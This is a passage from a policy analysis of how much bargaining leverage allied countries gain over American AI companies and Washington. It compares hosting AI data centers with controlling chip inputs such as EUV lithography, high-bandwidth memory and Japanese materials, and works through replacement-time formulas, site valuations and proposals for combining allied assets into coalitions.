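Suppose that hosts with a share *s* of the world's compute withdraw all of it. The other countries then have to grow to restore the old total, and the time this takes depends on how fast the world's compute is doubling:

- growth needed = s ÷ (1 − s)
- time needed = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − s))

If hosts with 10% of capacity withdrew it, the remaining capacity would have to grow by 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 11%, to replace it. If compute doubles every seven months, that would take 7 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.9), or about 1.1 months.

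Seven months corresponds to growth of 3.3-fold a year, Epoch AI's average since 2022. Growth was 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and Europe 2031 projects only 1.25-fold a year by 2031, measured in power. The table gives the replacement time in months at each rate.

| Host share | Growth the rest needs | At 3.3-fold a year | At 2.6-fold a year | At 1.25-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (central estimate for the allies in 2031) | 5.3% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
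| 6% (central estimate for the end of 2026) | 6.4% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 11.1% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| 18% (the allies in 2031 if Europe reached 15%) | 22.0% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 10.7 |

At today's growth rate, the rest of the world would replace the whole allied group's computing capacity in less than a month. This is discouraging for the group, but it assumes that only chips are in short supply.

Refusing a new data center also has a different effect from switching off a running one. Europe 2031 argues that the chip industry is already producing at close to its maximum, regardless of where the chips go. A country that refuses a new site therefore doesn't change the world's total compute, because the chips go to another site. Switching off a running site does reduce the total, until the owner moves the chips or finds others.

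Both cases require a building with power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new American site takes about 18 months to start running if it generates its own power with gas turbines, and 30 months if it waits for the grid. If companies have already committed every site elsewhere, replacing the 4.2 GW that the allies probably host would take at least a year and a half. Because world capacity is growing 2.2-fold a year, 4.2 GW would fall from 6% of the total at the end of 2026 to 3% a year later.

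CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 was about $8 billion for each gigawatt it had running on average. By that rough measure, if American companies own half of the allied capacity, losing that half would cost them around $18 billion a year in revenue. The largest American technology companies are spending some $670 billion this year on compute clusters, so they could absorb the loss, though they would certainly notice it.

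Some cloud companies might even gain. Suppose that customers cut their use of AI chips by 0.5% for every 1% rise in the rental price. Withdrawing 6% of the world's compute would then raise prices by about 12%, and a cloud company that lost 4% of its chips would earn 7 to 8% more from the rest than it had from all of them. The 0.5% figure is an assumption, and long-term contracts would delay the effect. Oil exporters that cut production earn more on the barrels they keep selling, but a host that shuts down an American company's data center has no other chips to profit from. The higher price goes to the owners of chips elsewhere, and the customers who pay it include the host's own businesses.

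### What a company would pay for a faster site

If a host refuses a site before construction, the company loses the difference in value between that site and its next-best option. The most detailed public tool for estimating this difference is the model that Phillips-Robins and colleagues used to compare 100 MW sites in ten countries. The model assumes that a large cloud company pays for each site out of its own profits and fills it with Nvidia GB200 chips, which it replaces every four years. The chips initially rent for $10 an hour each and are busy 70% of the time. The model adds up twelve years of revenue and costs, plus the site's remaining value at the end, and discounts future money at 6% a year. Under these assumptions, an American site is worth about $10 billion.

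The researchers then changed one assumption at a time. Opening a year late cost $543 million, doubling the electricity price cost $441 million, and losing the tax breaks that American states typically offer cost $338 million. A 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of the tariff, cost $172 million.

The cost of delay comes almost entirely from discounting, because the revenue still arrives, only later. Delaying profits by one year at a 6% discount rate lowers their present value by 5.7%, close to the model's figure of about 5.5%. That figure leaves out what an AI lab might lose if a competitor trained a stronger model in the meantime, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe as a further cost of delay. A lab that believes it is in a close race would therefore pay more to avoid a delay than the model implies.

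The most a company would accept in conditions can be written as:

maximum cost of conditions = value of the host's site − value of the next-best site

If the two sites differ only in opening date, the model's delay figures are the answer. The last column shows them multiplied by ten, which is reasonable because most data center costs grow in proportion to size.

| The host's site opens earlier by | Value to the company, 100 MW | Value to the company, 1 GW |
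|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million | $1.8 billion |
| 6 months | $353 million | $3.5 billion |
| 12 months | $543 million | $5.4 billion |
| 18 months | $877 million | $8.8 billion |

The steps are uneven because the model discounts by whole calendar years.

A host that could offer a gigawatt a full year before anyone else could impose conditions costing up to $5.4 billion, or about $650 million a year when spread over twelve years at 6%. On the model's assumptions, the site would earn around $24 billion in its first full year, so the conditions would take less than 3% of that revenue.

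That limit rules out some demands but not others. In the model, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%. If the effect is the same in the other direction, requiring the company to give away 3% of its computing time would lower the value by about 5%, nearly as much as a year's head start is worth. A host could not get 10% for its universities this way, even with an eighteen-month head start. Guaranteed access to the strongest models at the market price would cost the company far less, since it earns money from those sales. So would a duty to report who rents the chips. A host coalition might win such conditions with little bargaining weight, unless the company's own government forbids them.

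The dollar figures may well be too high. The model's first-year revenue is about $24 million per megawatt, roughly three times what CoreWeave earned in 2025, though the two figures are not directly comparable because CoreWeave's fleet includes older chips on long contracts. In another Epoch AI model, a 1 GW American site costs a total of $8.5 million per megawatt each year, which would leave an unusually large profit if revenue were $24 million. If revenue were 20% lower than Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume, the site would be worth about a third less, and a year's delay would cost about $360 million instead of $543 million.

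### Most allied sites are slower

A host can use speed as a bargaining advantage only if its sites are faster than those elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the time to power at 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. They are moderately to highly confident in the American estimate, which uses 20 large projects tracked by Epoch AI, and less confident in the others, some of which depend mainly on two or three projects.

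On these averages, a company that built in Germany instead of the United States would lose 18 months, worth about $880 million per 100 MW. It would have no reason to accept conditions on top of that delay.

Britain is worse placed than its 10-month disadvantage suggests, because its industrial electricity costs about three times as much as America's. A data center paying that price would spend roughly $880 million more, twice the $441 million for a doubling of the price. Adding about $480 million for the ten months brings the gap to nearly $1.4 billion, or 14% of the site's value. Britain's AI Growth Zones promise faster grid connections and discounted electricity, which would reduce both parts of the gap. But a developer would see these benefits as making up for a disadvantage, so they give Britain little to bargain with.

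A one-year delay to American projects would drop the United States from second place to fifth by site value, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Finland and Canada, which belong to the allied group, rank below an American site that opens on time and above one that opens a year late. Their sites could therefore be worth at most 5.5% more than the late American one, or $5.5 billion per gigawatt.

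Even then, Finland and Canada would face competition. In the model, a site in the UAE is worth 3.5% more than an American site that opens on time, so a company willing to build in the Gulf would have no reason to give Finland better terms for its speed. India could also take the project, and it would rank second if its projects moved a year faster. A coalition could stop Finland and Canada from undercutting each other, but it couldn't control what the UAE and India offered.

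War has made the Gulf a less attractive alternative. In March 2026 Iran struck two of Amazon's data centers in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the effects of war on the Emirates. In their model, a short war that delays projects by six months and makes insurance and construction more expensive would drop the Emirates 1.7% behind the United States. A longer war with a one-year delay would drop them 7.8% behind, to sixth place. The researchers warn that good data on the war's effects is hard to find.

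Averages also hide differences between the sites companies choose among. Grid connections take up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the busiest American market, but one to three years in the United States overall. The first phase of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, was running in well under a year and a half. An American company's next-best site is therefore often in another American state. Grid queues are often long in allied countries, at up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and more than five around Tokyo. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung considers land, water, power and the grid a greater limit on Europe's data center plans than capital or hardware.

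A few allied sites could still be faster to bring online than any available in the United States. France has identified twelve locations that already have land permits and four more next to power stations, for which it promises "almost immediate grid connection". A host with sites like these can ask for something in return, but only for as many gigawatts as the sites can supply.

Speed matters less when a company needs capacity close to its customers, either because of data rules or because live translation and industrial robots need quick responses. It can't use a site in Texas instead. Rental prices show how much this could be worth. In January 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared Google's and Amazon's prices for Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Prices were within about 10% of each other in most countries but 23% higher in South Korea. If a Korean site could earn that premium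 for its whole life, it would be worth some 39% more, far more than the 8% or so it loses through slower construction. New sites would probably compete much of the premium away. Still, access to a country's customers may give it more bargaining weight than its share of the world's chips does, and a small host with valuable customers can use that access too.

### After the chips are installed

A government gains bargaining power once a company has built in its territory, because the company can no longer leave without losing money. The Harvard economist Raymond Vernon called this shift the *obsolescing bargain* in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book on multinational companies. A government that wants a foreign company to build a mine offers generous terms to attract it. Once the mine is finished, the company's threat to go elsewhere loses its force, and the government can raise taxes or rewrite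 the contract. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reach the same view of data centers without using Vernon's term. They expect a government to have an easier time regulating, inspecting and negotiating with a company that has sunk capital in its territory than with one serving it from another continent.

Most of the cost of an AI data center is for equipment that can be moved by truck. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion going to servers and networking and $12 billion to buildings, land and utility works. Its earlier estimate was $44 billion, with about the same share, $30 billion, going to IT hardware. Bank of America estimates that IT equipment makes up about 80% of the cost of current sites and will make up 84% with Nvidia's Rubin chips.

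Not all of the $12 billion is fixed in place. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cites the investment firm Bernstein's estimate that about 6% of total spending goes to generators and turbines and 4% to backup power supplies. An owner could remove and resell much of that equipment, so the part that can't be moved is probably $8 to $12 billion per gigawatt.

Moving the chips also costs time, and chips lose value whether or not they are running. If $26 billion of equipment lasts four years, each idle month wastes about $0.5 billion. An owner leaving a new 1 GW site would therefore lose:

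- $8–12 billion for the parts it leaves behind.
- About $1.6 billion if another site with power is ready in three months, or almost $10 billion if finding one takes 18 months.

The total is $10 to $14 billion in the first case and $18 to $22 billion in the second. Before construction, a site that opened a year earlier than the alternative was worth $5.4 billion to the company. The host's bargaining weight therefore grows two- to fourfold once the chips are installed, so Vernon's argument holds to some extent for data centers.

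The host's leverage over the company weakens much sooner than it would with a mine. After about four years the chips are out of date, and the host again needs the company, which must decide whether to spend another $26 billion at the same site. How often this happens depends on how long chips stay useful, which is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW site costs $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Companies also build in phases and can stop between them. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025, and a company unhappy with a host government could do the same without moving any chips.

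The obsolescing bargain can turn against the host when American companies rent their data centers. If Canada later imposed conditions that drove Bell's American tenants out of Sherwood, they would take their chips and leave Bell with an empty building. Microsoft has even less to lose at Narvik, where it only rents from Nscale. Renting protects American companies from the host's later demands, whether or not they chose it for that reason.

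Companies can also foresee the change in bargaining power. Before building, they can insist on long contracts, fixed tax rates or the right to take disputes to international arbitration. A host that breaks such promises may gain once, but companies will consider the breach when deciding where to build next. Because the industry is growing so fast, future capacity is worth more than existing capacity, so hosts have a strong reason to keep their promises.

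A shutdown would also hurt the host immediately, because AI output can't be stored the way gas can. Hospitals, banks and ministries whose data must stay in the country would lose service the same day. A threat to cut the power is therefore most believable against a site that serves foreign users, such as a lab's overflow capacity in northern Norway, and least believable against a cloud region in Frankfurt.

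### Three views of hosting

*Europe 2031* argues that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to restrict a continent's access to AI models if that continent already owns "a meaningful share of global AI compute". It doesn't say how large that share must be. An earlier copy of the forecast used 50% as its example (Europe 2031). If half of the world's compute were lost, the rest would have to double to replace it, which would take about nine months at the 2026 growth rate and three years at the rate expected for 2031. The published version sets its ambitious target at 15%. Although it says "owns", its European total counts every AI site in Europe, including those that American companies own.

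The proposal behind the Europe 2031 scenario is that Europe would let American cloud companies build data centers there on a very large scale in return for guaranteed access to the strongest models. *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Frederike's critical reading of the scenario, describes a negotiating group convened by the Netherlands, Germany and France, which governments such as those of Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea would join. Juijn, who co-wrote the scenario, would prefer European-owned data centers but accepts American ones as part of the trade-off, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*.

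In an exchange of this kind, the company agrees to the terms when it wants the site, and the government can enforce them later because the company would lose billions by leaving. The weakness is that someone other than the company may cut off access.

In June 2026, three days after the scenario's publication, the US government pushed Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most capable models, according to AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading* (2026). The scenario had placed such restrictions in 2029. In Tech Policy Press' *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong*, one of the scenario's writers suggested that the government wanted to teach Anthropic a lesson but also had real security concerns about the model. Europe's share of the world's AI compute, perhaps 3 to 5% at the time, did not prevent the decision.

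One case can't settle whether a larger share of capacity would have given Europe bargaining weight. But the order came from the US government, while any European measure against data centers would have hurt Amazon, Microsoft or Anthropic. Europe would have had to rely on those companies to lobby the US government, and Anthropic was already in conflict with it.

Leicht, in *Datacenter Delusions*, doubts that most middle powers are building with a purpose. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, wrote the essay after the United States agreed in May 2025 to let the Emirates buy large numbers of Nvidia chips. He describes four levels of capacity that would be useful at home:

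- running a few sensitive or time-critical AI services
- running all the AI that the country uses
- training specialised models, for example for the military
- training models that compete with the world's best.

Beyond these levels, a country could produce enough compute to export it, as an "AI oil state". Leicht found that most national projects were heading for 100,000 to 500,000 H100e within two years, without a clear plan to reach any of the levels. He expected the EU's gigafactories and France's plans together to make up perhaps 2% of the world's compute by early 2027. The EU had still not picked any gigafactory sites in November 2026, so even that timing was too optimistic.

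Leicht suggests a rough benchmark for exporters of around 5% of world production, the share a major oil power controlled in the 2010s. AI exporters might need more because they have no organisation like OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, or less because nobody can stockpile AI output. The allied group's combined 6% would meet the 5% benchmark, but no single member would, except perhaps Europe as a whole on the most generous estimates.

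The oil benchmark probably sets the bar too low, because oil supply grows far more slowly than computing capacity. If oil production outside a group of exporters grew by 1.5% a year, replacing 5% of world supply would take almost three and a half years. Replacing 5% of the world's compute at 2026 growth would take less than three weeks, or about 18 months if new sites were the limit. An oil state also normally controls its own oil. Leicht's exporter can invent a repair or an energy shortage to pressure its customers, and could switch sides in a conflict between the United States and China. A European government hosting Microsoft's chips can use only its permits and its power supply. Seizing the chips would endanger the next delivery, which Washington can block.

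Leicht's argument about speed holds up better. He thinks that an AI oil state's lasting advantage would be its ability to get chips running quickly, and that the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea clearly lack this ability. The timelines in the data center model support his view for Britain, South Korea and Germany. They are more favorable for Finland, an EU member that approves permits in parallel and has surplus wind power.

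Phillips-Robins and colleagues take a third position, though they also use the comparison with OPEC. They argue that even a single-digit share of world compute would probably be enough to inflict substantial costs if the hosts could credibly threaten to take it offline. The estimate of $18 billion a year for the American-owned half of allied capacity supports their claim about costs. Making the threat credible would be harder, given who would suffer from a shutdown.

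However, they want the allies to join a loose coalition led by the United States rather than use this power against American companies. The United States would gain land, electricity and political support for construction, while the allies would gain investment and a say in AI rules. The United States, its allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone. They write that Europeans who want technology partnerships with Washington will have to show what Europe can contribute, and they criticise Brussels for concentrating on regulating American companies.

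Whether this is good advice depends on how much the United States needs the help. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say it can't build the world's AI infrastructure alone, but their model ranks it second of ten countries, and they note that large American projects currently move faster than those in most other places. If that remains true, the allies would be useful but replaceable members of a coalition with the United States. If American construction slows, they could ask for much more, inside such a coalition or outside it. The researchers add that a member's standing in a group of middle powers acting without the United States would also depend on how fast it could build.

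### The share and the scarcity that would matter

The replacement formula can be turned around to ask how large a share hosts would need for their withdrawal to set the world back by a full year. If compute grows *g*-fold a year, the answer is:

share = 1 − (1 ÷ g)

If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the hosts would need 62% of the world's total to cause a one-year setback. The United States alone has that much. At the 1.25-fold growth that Europe 2031 expects by 2031, they would need 20%, and 11% would cause a six-month setback. The central estimate for the allied group's share in 2031 is about 5%. The group comes close to 20% only in the scenario where Europe reaches 15% and the other allies finish everything they have announced, for a total of 18%. Slower industry growth would therefore add more to the hosts' bargaining weight than any plausible increase in their share.

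A shortage of American sites would help them sooner. By the model's estimate, the shortage would have to delay typical American projects by about a year before Finland and Canada became better choices. Losing on-site gas turbines would not be enough by itself, because it would raise the estimated American average only from 24 months to the 30 months of a grid connection. A turbine shortage would also slow other countries that planned to use turbines.

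The power supply for American data centers shows signs of strain. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, says it has sold its production through 2028, and buyers of large transformers in North America wait more than two years on average. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills that would block new data centers, at least temporarily. But the American grid has spare capacity at most hours. The IEA calculates that the United States and the EU could add about 110 GW of new data centers if the sites reduced their demand 1% of the time. That is more than the world's AI capacity at the end of 2026. If operators accepted such terms, much of the shortage would disappear, and the hosts' advantage with it.

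Grid shortages could also weaken the hosts' bargaining position. If Dutch and German grids are even fuller than Virginia's, companies that can't get power in the United States will go to Finland, Canada or the Gulf, and the other allied hosts will gain nothing. A coalition of hosts would then split easily. Finland could make its own deals, offering quick grid connections in return for jobs and tax revenue, while Germany would want Finland to hold out for access to models.

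Governments can at least move faster. In testimony, one of RAND's European researchers recommended special zones in which a single EU authority approves data centers within a fixed time limit. The researcher also recommended that the EU set its compute targets as a percentage of the world total, which would keep governments from counting it as progress when European capacity triples while the world's also triples. If their sites can get power, the zones would probably do more for bargaining weight, because a company will accept conditions for a site that opens a year early, whether the country hosts 2% of the world's compute or 10%.

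## How hosting compares with allied control of chip supply

The allied group probably hosts about 6% of the world's AI compute, and other countries could replace that within a month if chips were the only limit. Some of these countries supply a far larger share of what goes into AI chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes every EUV lithography machine. Two South Korean companies sell most of the *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacked memory that sits next to the processor and feeds it data. Japanese companies lead in silicon wafers and in *photoresist*, the light-sensitive chemical used to transfer a circuit pattern onto a wafer.

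The formula for replacing a host's share *s* of compute, s ÷ (1 − s), works for these inputs too.

| Allied asset | Share and date | Growth needed from all others | Who would lose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute hosted (whole group) | 6%, end of 2026 | 6% | American cloud companies and local users |
| Silicon wafers (two Japanese companies) | 44%, 2025 | 79% | Chipmakers in most countries |
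| Photoresist (three Japanese companies) | 60.5%, 2025 | 153% | Chipmakers, especially in Taiwan and South Korea |
| HBM (two Korean companies) | 82%, second quarter of 2026 | 460% | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon |
| EUV machines (ASML) | 100%, November 2026 | No other supplier | Chipmakers in South Korea and Taiwan |

Other suppliers could also replace lost computing capacity much faster than lost chip production. Other countries would add the missing 6% of compute through their ordinary building. A new chip factory takes two to four years, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. If there is only one supplier, no other supplier can expand to fill the gap.

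### Lithography

China's experience suggests that replacing ASML would take at least seven years. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. Seven years later ASML was still the only commercial maker of EUV machines, according to *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle as Netherlands Vows to Resist* (Bakolia, 2026). ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists 5,100 suppliers, which suggests how much a competitor would have to reproduce.

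Chinese chipmakers found a partial substitute. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that they bought more than $13 billion of older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines between 2024 and early 2026 and expose each wafer several times. This method costs more and wastes more chips, but Huawei uses it to make its AI chips. Many of the DUV machines also came from ASML.

Refusing to sell new EUV machines would take effect slowly, because factories would keep using the ones they have. Refusing to service those machines would work faster. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), yields from DUV machines in China are expected to fall within 12 to 18 months without maintenance.

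The damage would also reach allied manufacturers and consumers before AI companies. Memory manufacturers account for most of ASML's revenue, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*, and the two largest, Samsung and SK hynix, are both from South Korea, a US ally. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). In a shortage they could outbid phone and laptop makers, whose customers would notice first. This protection is shrinking because Nvidia's Rubin chips move to a newer production process, where AI will take a larger share of capacity.

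### High-bandwidth memory

Restricting Korean memory would target AI companies more precisely, because almost nobody else buys high-bandwidth memory (HBM). 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, reports estimates by the market research firm Counterpoint that SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%. The Korean share is about 82%, because the figures add up to 101%, presumably through rounding. A year earlier SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so sales have shifted between the two companies while their combined share has hardly changed.

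By a rough calculation, control of chip supply gives allies more leverage than hosting does. On Europe 2031's figures, the world adds about 36 GW of AI capacity in 2026, or 3 GW a month. If every AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory and Korean companies supply 82% of it, a complete halt in their supply would hold back about 2.5 GW a month once stocks ran out. After two months, the delayed capacity would exceed the 4.2 GW that the whole allied group probably hosts.

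Micron could not fill the gap soon. It would need 5.6 times its present HBM output, which would take two and a half years even if it doubled production every year. *삼성 이어 마이크론도 "HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중"* (김, 2026) calls limited capacity the company's greatest weakness. Micron plans to start shipping from a new factory in Taiwan in mid-2027, and its packaging plant in Singapore should help from the first half of that year.

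The cost to South Korea would be high too. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, and memory was probably around $31 billion of that. About $25 billion of the memory spending would have gone to the Korean makers. They have also signed long-term contracts for most of their capacity, and a government order to stop shipments would put them in breach of those contracts.

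South Korea does not fully control these exports either. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new US export controls closed that market to it. The US government has therefore already restricted where Korean memory may go, although it cannot use a ban on sales to make Samsung sell to anyone.

### Japanese materials

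Japan's Shin-Etsu and SUMCO had 44.1% of the silicon wafer market in 2025, and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu had 60.5% of the photoresist market, according to a Japanese survey reported in cnyes' *日本維持半導體材料全球龍頭地位*. These figures leave out smaller Japanese firms. Including wafer makers in Germany and South Korea would raise the allied group's wafer share further.

For the most advanced photoresists, the market shares understate Japan's position. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production* reports that a handful of Japanese companies make nearly all the EUV-grade material. Every new generation of chips needs a new formula, which the supplier and the chipmaker refine over hundreds of test cycles. In April 2026 JSR set up a joint venture for a plant in Taiwan, which it expects to open in 2028 at the earliest, even though it already has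 the chemistry and TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, asked for the plant. A newcomer without the chemistry or such a customer would presumably need much longer.

Japan has used materials for political pressure once, in 2019, when it restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, treats this as coercion that backfired. That seems only partly right. Two years after the restrictions, Jang's *Japan Accelerates Semiconductor Process Market Share... Domestic Technology Still 'Scarce'* described South Korea's dependence on Japanese core materials as a continuing problem. Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era* reports that South Korea makes general-purpose materials at home but again depends on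 Japan for cutting-edge ones. So Japan lost some of its general-purpose business but kept the materials that are hard to copy. A second attempt would give Taiwan and the United States the same reason to look for other suppliers.

### Tying chip inputs to data center conditions

A host government deals directly with the company that wants to build a data center. As a condition of the site, it can require the developer to sell its strongest model to the country's public bodies, and the developer can accept or leave. The Dutch company ASML, by contrast, sells its machines to TSMC and SK hynix, which sell to Nvidia, which sells to Microsoft, which rents the chips to OpenAI. If the Netherlands withheld machines until OpenAI guaranteed access to its models, TSMC would be harmed immediately but could not provide that access.

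Memory gives more direct leverage. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which need HBM, and also run data centers in allied countries. South Korea could at least make its request to the right companies, but it would still need a legal basis. Export licences usually serve security aims, and using them to win commercial access to AI models would go well beyond that purpose.

The losses and gains from withholding inputs would also fall on different countries. The Netherlands would risk ASML's sales, which the company expects to reach €44 to 45 billion in 2026, for conditions that would benefit Spain and Canada as much as itself. A country that refuses to host a data center mostly gives up only that data center. The other members would probably have to compensate the Dutch in advance, and none of the proposals discussed below explains how. Withholding inputs would also raise the price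 of chips for the allies' own projects, including the EU's gigafactories.

### What the United States could withhold

Brookings expects the United States to react even to a carefully framed middle-power effort. The responses it names are licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter end-use rules in cloud contracts, pressure through security relationships, and the use of Section 232, a US trade law that covers semiconductors and the equipment to make them.

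Models are the fastest of these to cut off. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so after the June 2026 order on foreign nationals it suspended the two affected models for all users, including Americans, until the government lifted the controls. Washington can therefore withdraw a model within days, but in this case it could not do so without hurting American companies and citizens.

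A ban on new chips would not affect data centers already running, but their owners would fall behind. With world compute growing 2.6-fold a year, a country that received no new chips for a year would fall to 38% of its previous share, so the allied group would go from 6% of world compute to a little over 2%. A cutoff of cloud services would do more damage, since American companies run much of the allied capacity.

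The two sides' measures would take effect at different speeds. Losing models or cloud services would hurt European users immediately. A halt in memory chip supplies would hurt American chip designers once their stocks ran out, and the effects of withholding lithography machines would take months or years to be felt. In a confrontation, the allies would have to endure the early losses before their strongest measure had much effect.

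The Netherlands is already in such a dispute, though about China. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt US restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. If they didn't, the US Commerce Department could claim jurisdiction over foreign machines that contain American technology. The bill would also end servicing of ASML machines in China, and the company's finance chief estimates that a full servicing ban would cut revenue by 14 to 15%. In November the Dutch trade minister said he would urge Washington not to enforce the law and would consider countermeasures with the EU.

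A US claim of jurisdiction can stop ASML from shipping to China, but it cannot make the Dutch government license a shipment to Texas. Still, the United States could presumably restrict the American technology in the machines, which would hurt ASML and, soon afterwards, every advanced chipmaker. The Dutch response has been defensive, and the reports mention no threat to withhold EUV machines. The Netherlands has the only complete monopoly in the group, and if it is this cautious about using that monopoly over its own exports, it is unlikely to use it over data centers.

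### How the chip shortage changes the balance

According to CNAS, electric power was the most common limit on AI construction in 2024 and 2025, but chip production is in 2026. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for its most advanced processes was about three times what it could supply. SK hynix's chief executive has said the memory shortage could last until 2030. New factories are under way, but memory makers cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money, and those cuts will affect supply for years.

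The shortage strengthens input suppliers because AI companies can't replace withheld memory by buying it elsewhere. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and the EUV machines to equip them. Governments could ask for something similar without making threats, such as a reserved quota of finished chips, and buyers already offering to pay for a factory would probably discuss it.

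Chip scarcity also gives the US government, which licenses chip exports, "greater leverage", according to CNAS. In March 2026, for example, after uncertainty over the rules had held up sales of H200 chips to China, Nvidia moved the production capacity to its new Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already ordered. An export ban normally costs the exporter money, but Nvidia had other customers waiting. It would also have other buyers for chips that Washington refused to license for Germany or Japan.

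CNAS nonetheless argues against restricting chip exports to allies. Most exported chips go into data centers that American companies build abroad, and cutting those off could make powered sites the bottleneck again. The warning is valid, but the amount of compute involved is limited. In early 2026, 12% of new compute went to everyone outside the United States and China. American sites would need to take only 15% more chips to absorb all of it, and fewer to absorb just the allies' share.

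Host countries gain least when chips are scarce, because a site is worth little without chips and chips can go to any site with power. If power becomes the main constraint again, hosts will benefit and memory makers will lose some of their advantage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that the bottleneck "goes back and forth". A coalition with both sites and chip inputs would have something scarce to offer in either case, which is a good argument for combining them.

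### Proposals for combining allied assets

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, a February 2026 paper from the London think tank Chatham House, describes four strategies. A country can specialise in part of the supply chain, align with one superpower, share capacity with other countries, or hedge by buying from several suppliers. The paper recommends that countries that specialise concentrate on one or two areas and block foreign takeovers of important companies. It cites as a warning Britain's failure to keep DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for more than $500 million. It suggests that these countries then make agreements with leading AI companies, trading their speciality for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute.

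This is the most direct plan for turning supply into access, but AI labs do not buy lithography machines or photoresist. Chatham House's best example of a successful exchange is the United Arab Emirates, which used its capital, energy and location to get large data centers and access to advanced models. Those are much the same things that a host coalition would offer.

Liu's essay, which the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge published in July, proposes small coalitions built around particular technologies. In one example, French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies each make a different part of the optical components for AI chips. When members depend on each other about equally, none can easily coerce the rest. Liu calls this "balanced interdependence" and expects it to deter pressure from the superpowers as well. Control of these inputs is better suited to deterring pressure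 than to making demands, since a government can keep the option of cutting off supply for years without the losses that using it would bring. The essay outlines a research project and does not specify what terms the coalitions should seek from AI companies.

Brookings, writing in September, rejects using lithography, memory or materials to apply pressure, because that would provoke the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. It wants them to pool large training runs and computing infrastructure, and to create demand through public purchasing. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and construction a year. Under its proposal, governments would commit a fixed share of their spending in areas such as telecommunications and critical infrastructure, and open their tenders to Japanese, Korean and European suppliers. Countries that contributed money, energy or technology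 would receive rights to the shared facilities that match their contributions.

Purchasing lets a government target an AI supplier directly, because the two sign the same contract. The government can require that its data be portable, for example, or that the service continue during a trade dispute. But the €2 trillion in purchasing covers everything from roads to medicines, and AI is a small part of it. World Trade Organization rules also limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, though Brookings believes security exceptions leave some room for it. Brookings estimates that a credible programme would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and acknowledges that existing European and national funds could plausibly supply only tens of billions.

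Brookings also recommends stockpiling advanced chips so that the coalition could withstand a cutoff. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* suggests the International Energy Agency as a precedent. Industrial countries founded the agency after the 1973 oil crisis, and its members must hold emergency reserves. Chips are less suited to stockpiling than oil because they are out of date in about four years. Allied data centers could instead provide a reserve of running chips that members agree to share in an emergency, which would waste less.

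Washington may object to any of these arrangements. Reuters reported in August on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on AI supply chains that Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined. According to Brookings, the draft says membership is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target appears to be a Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a coalition of allied hosts and suppliers. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.
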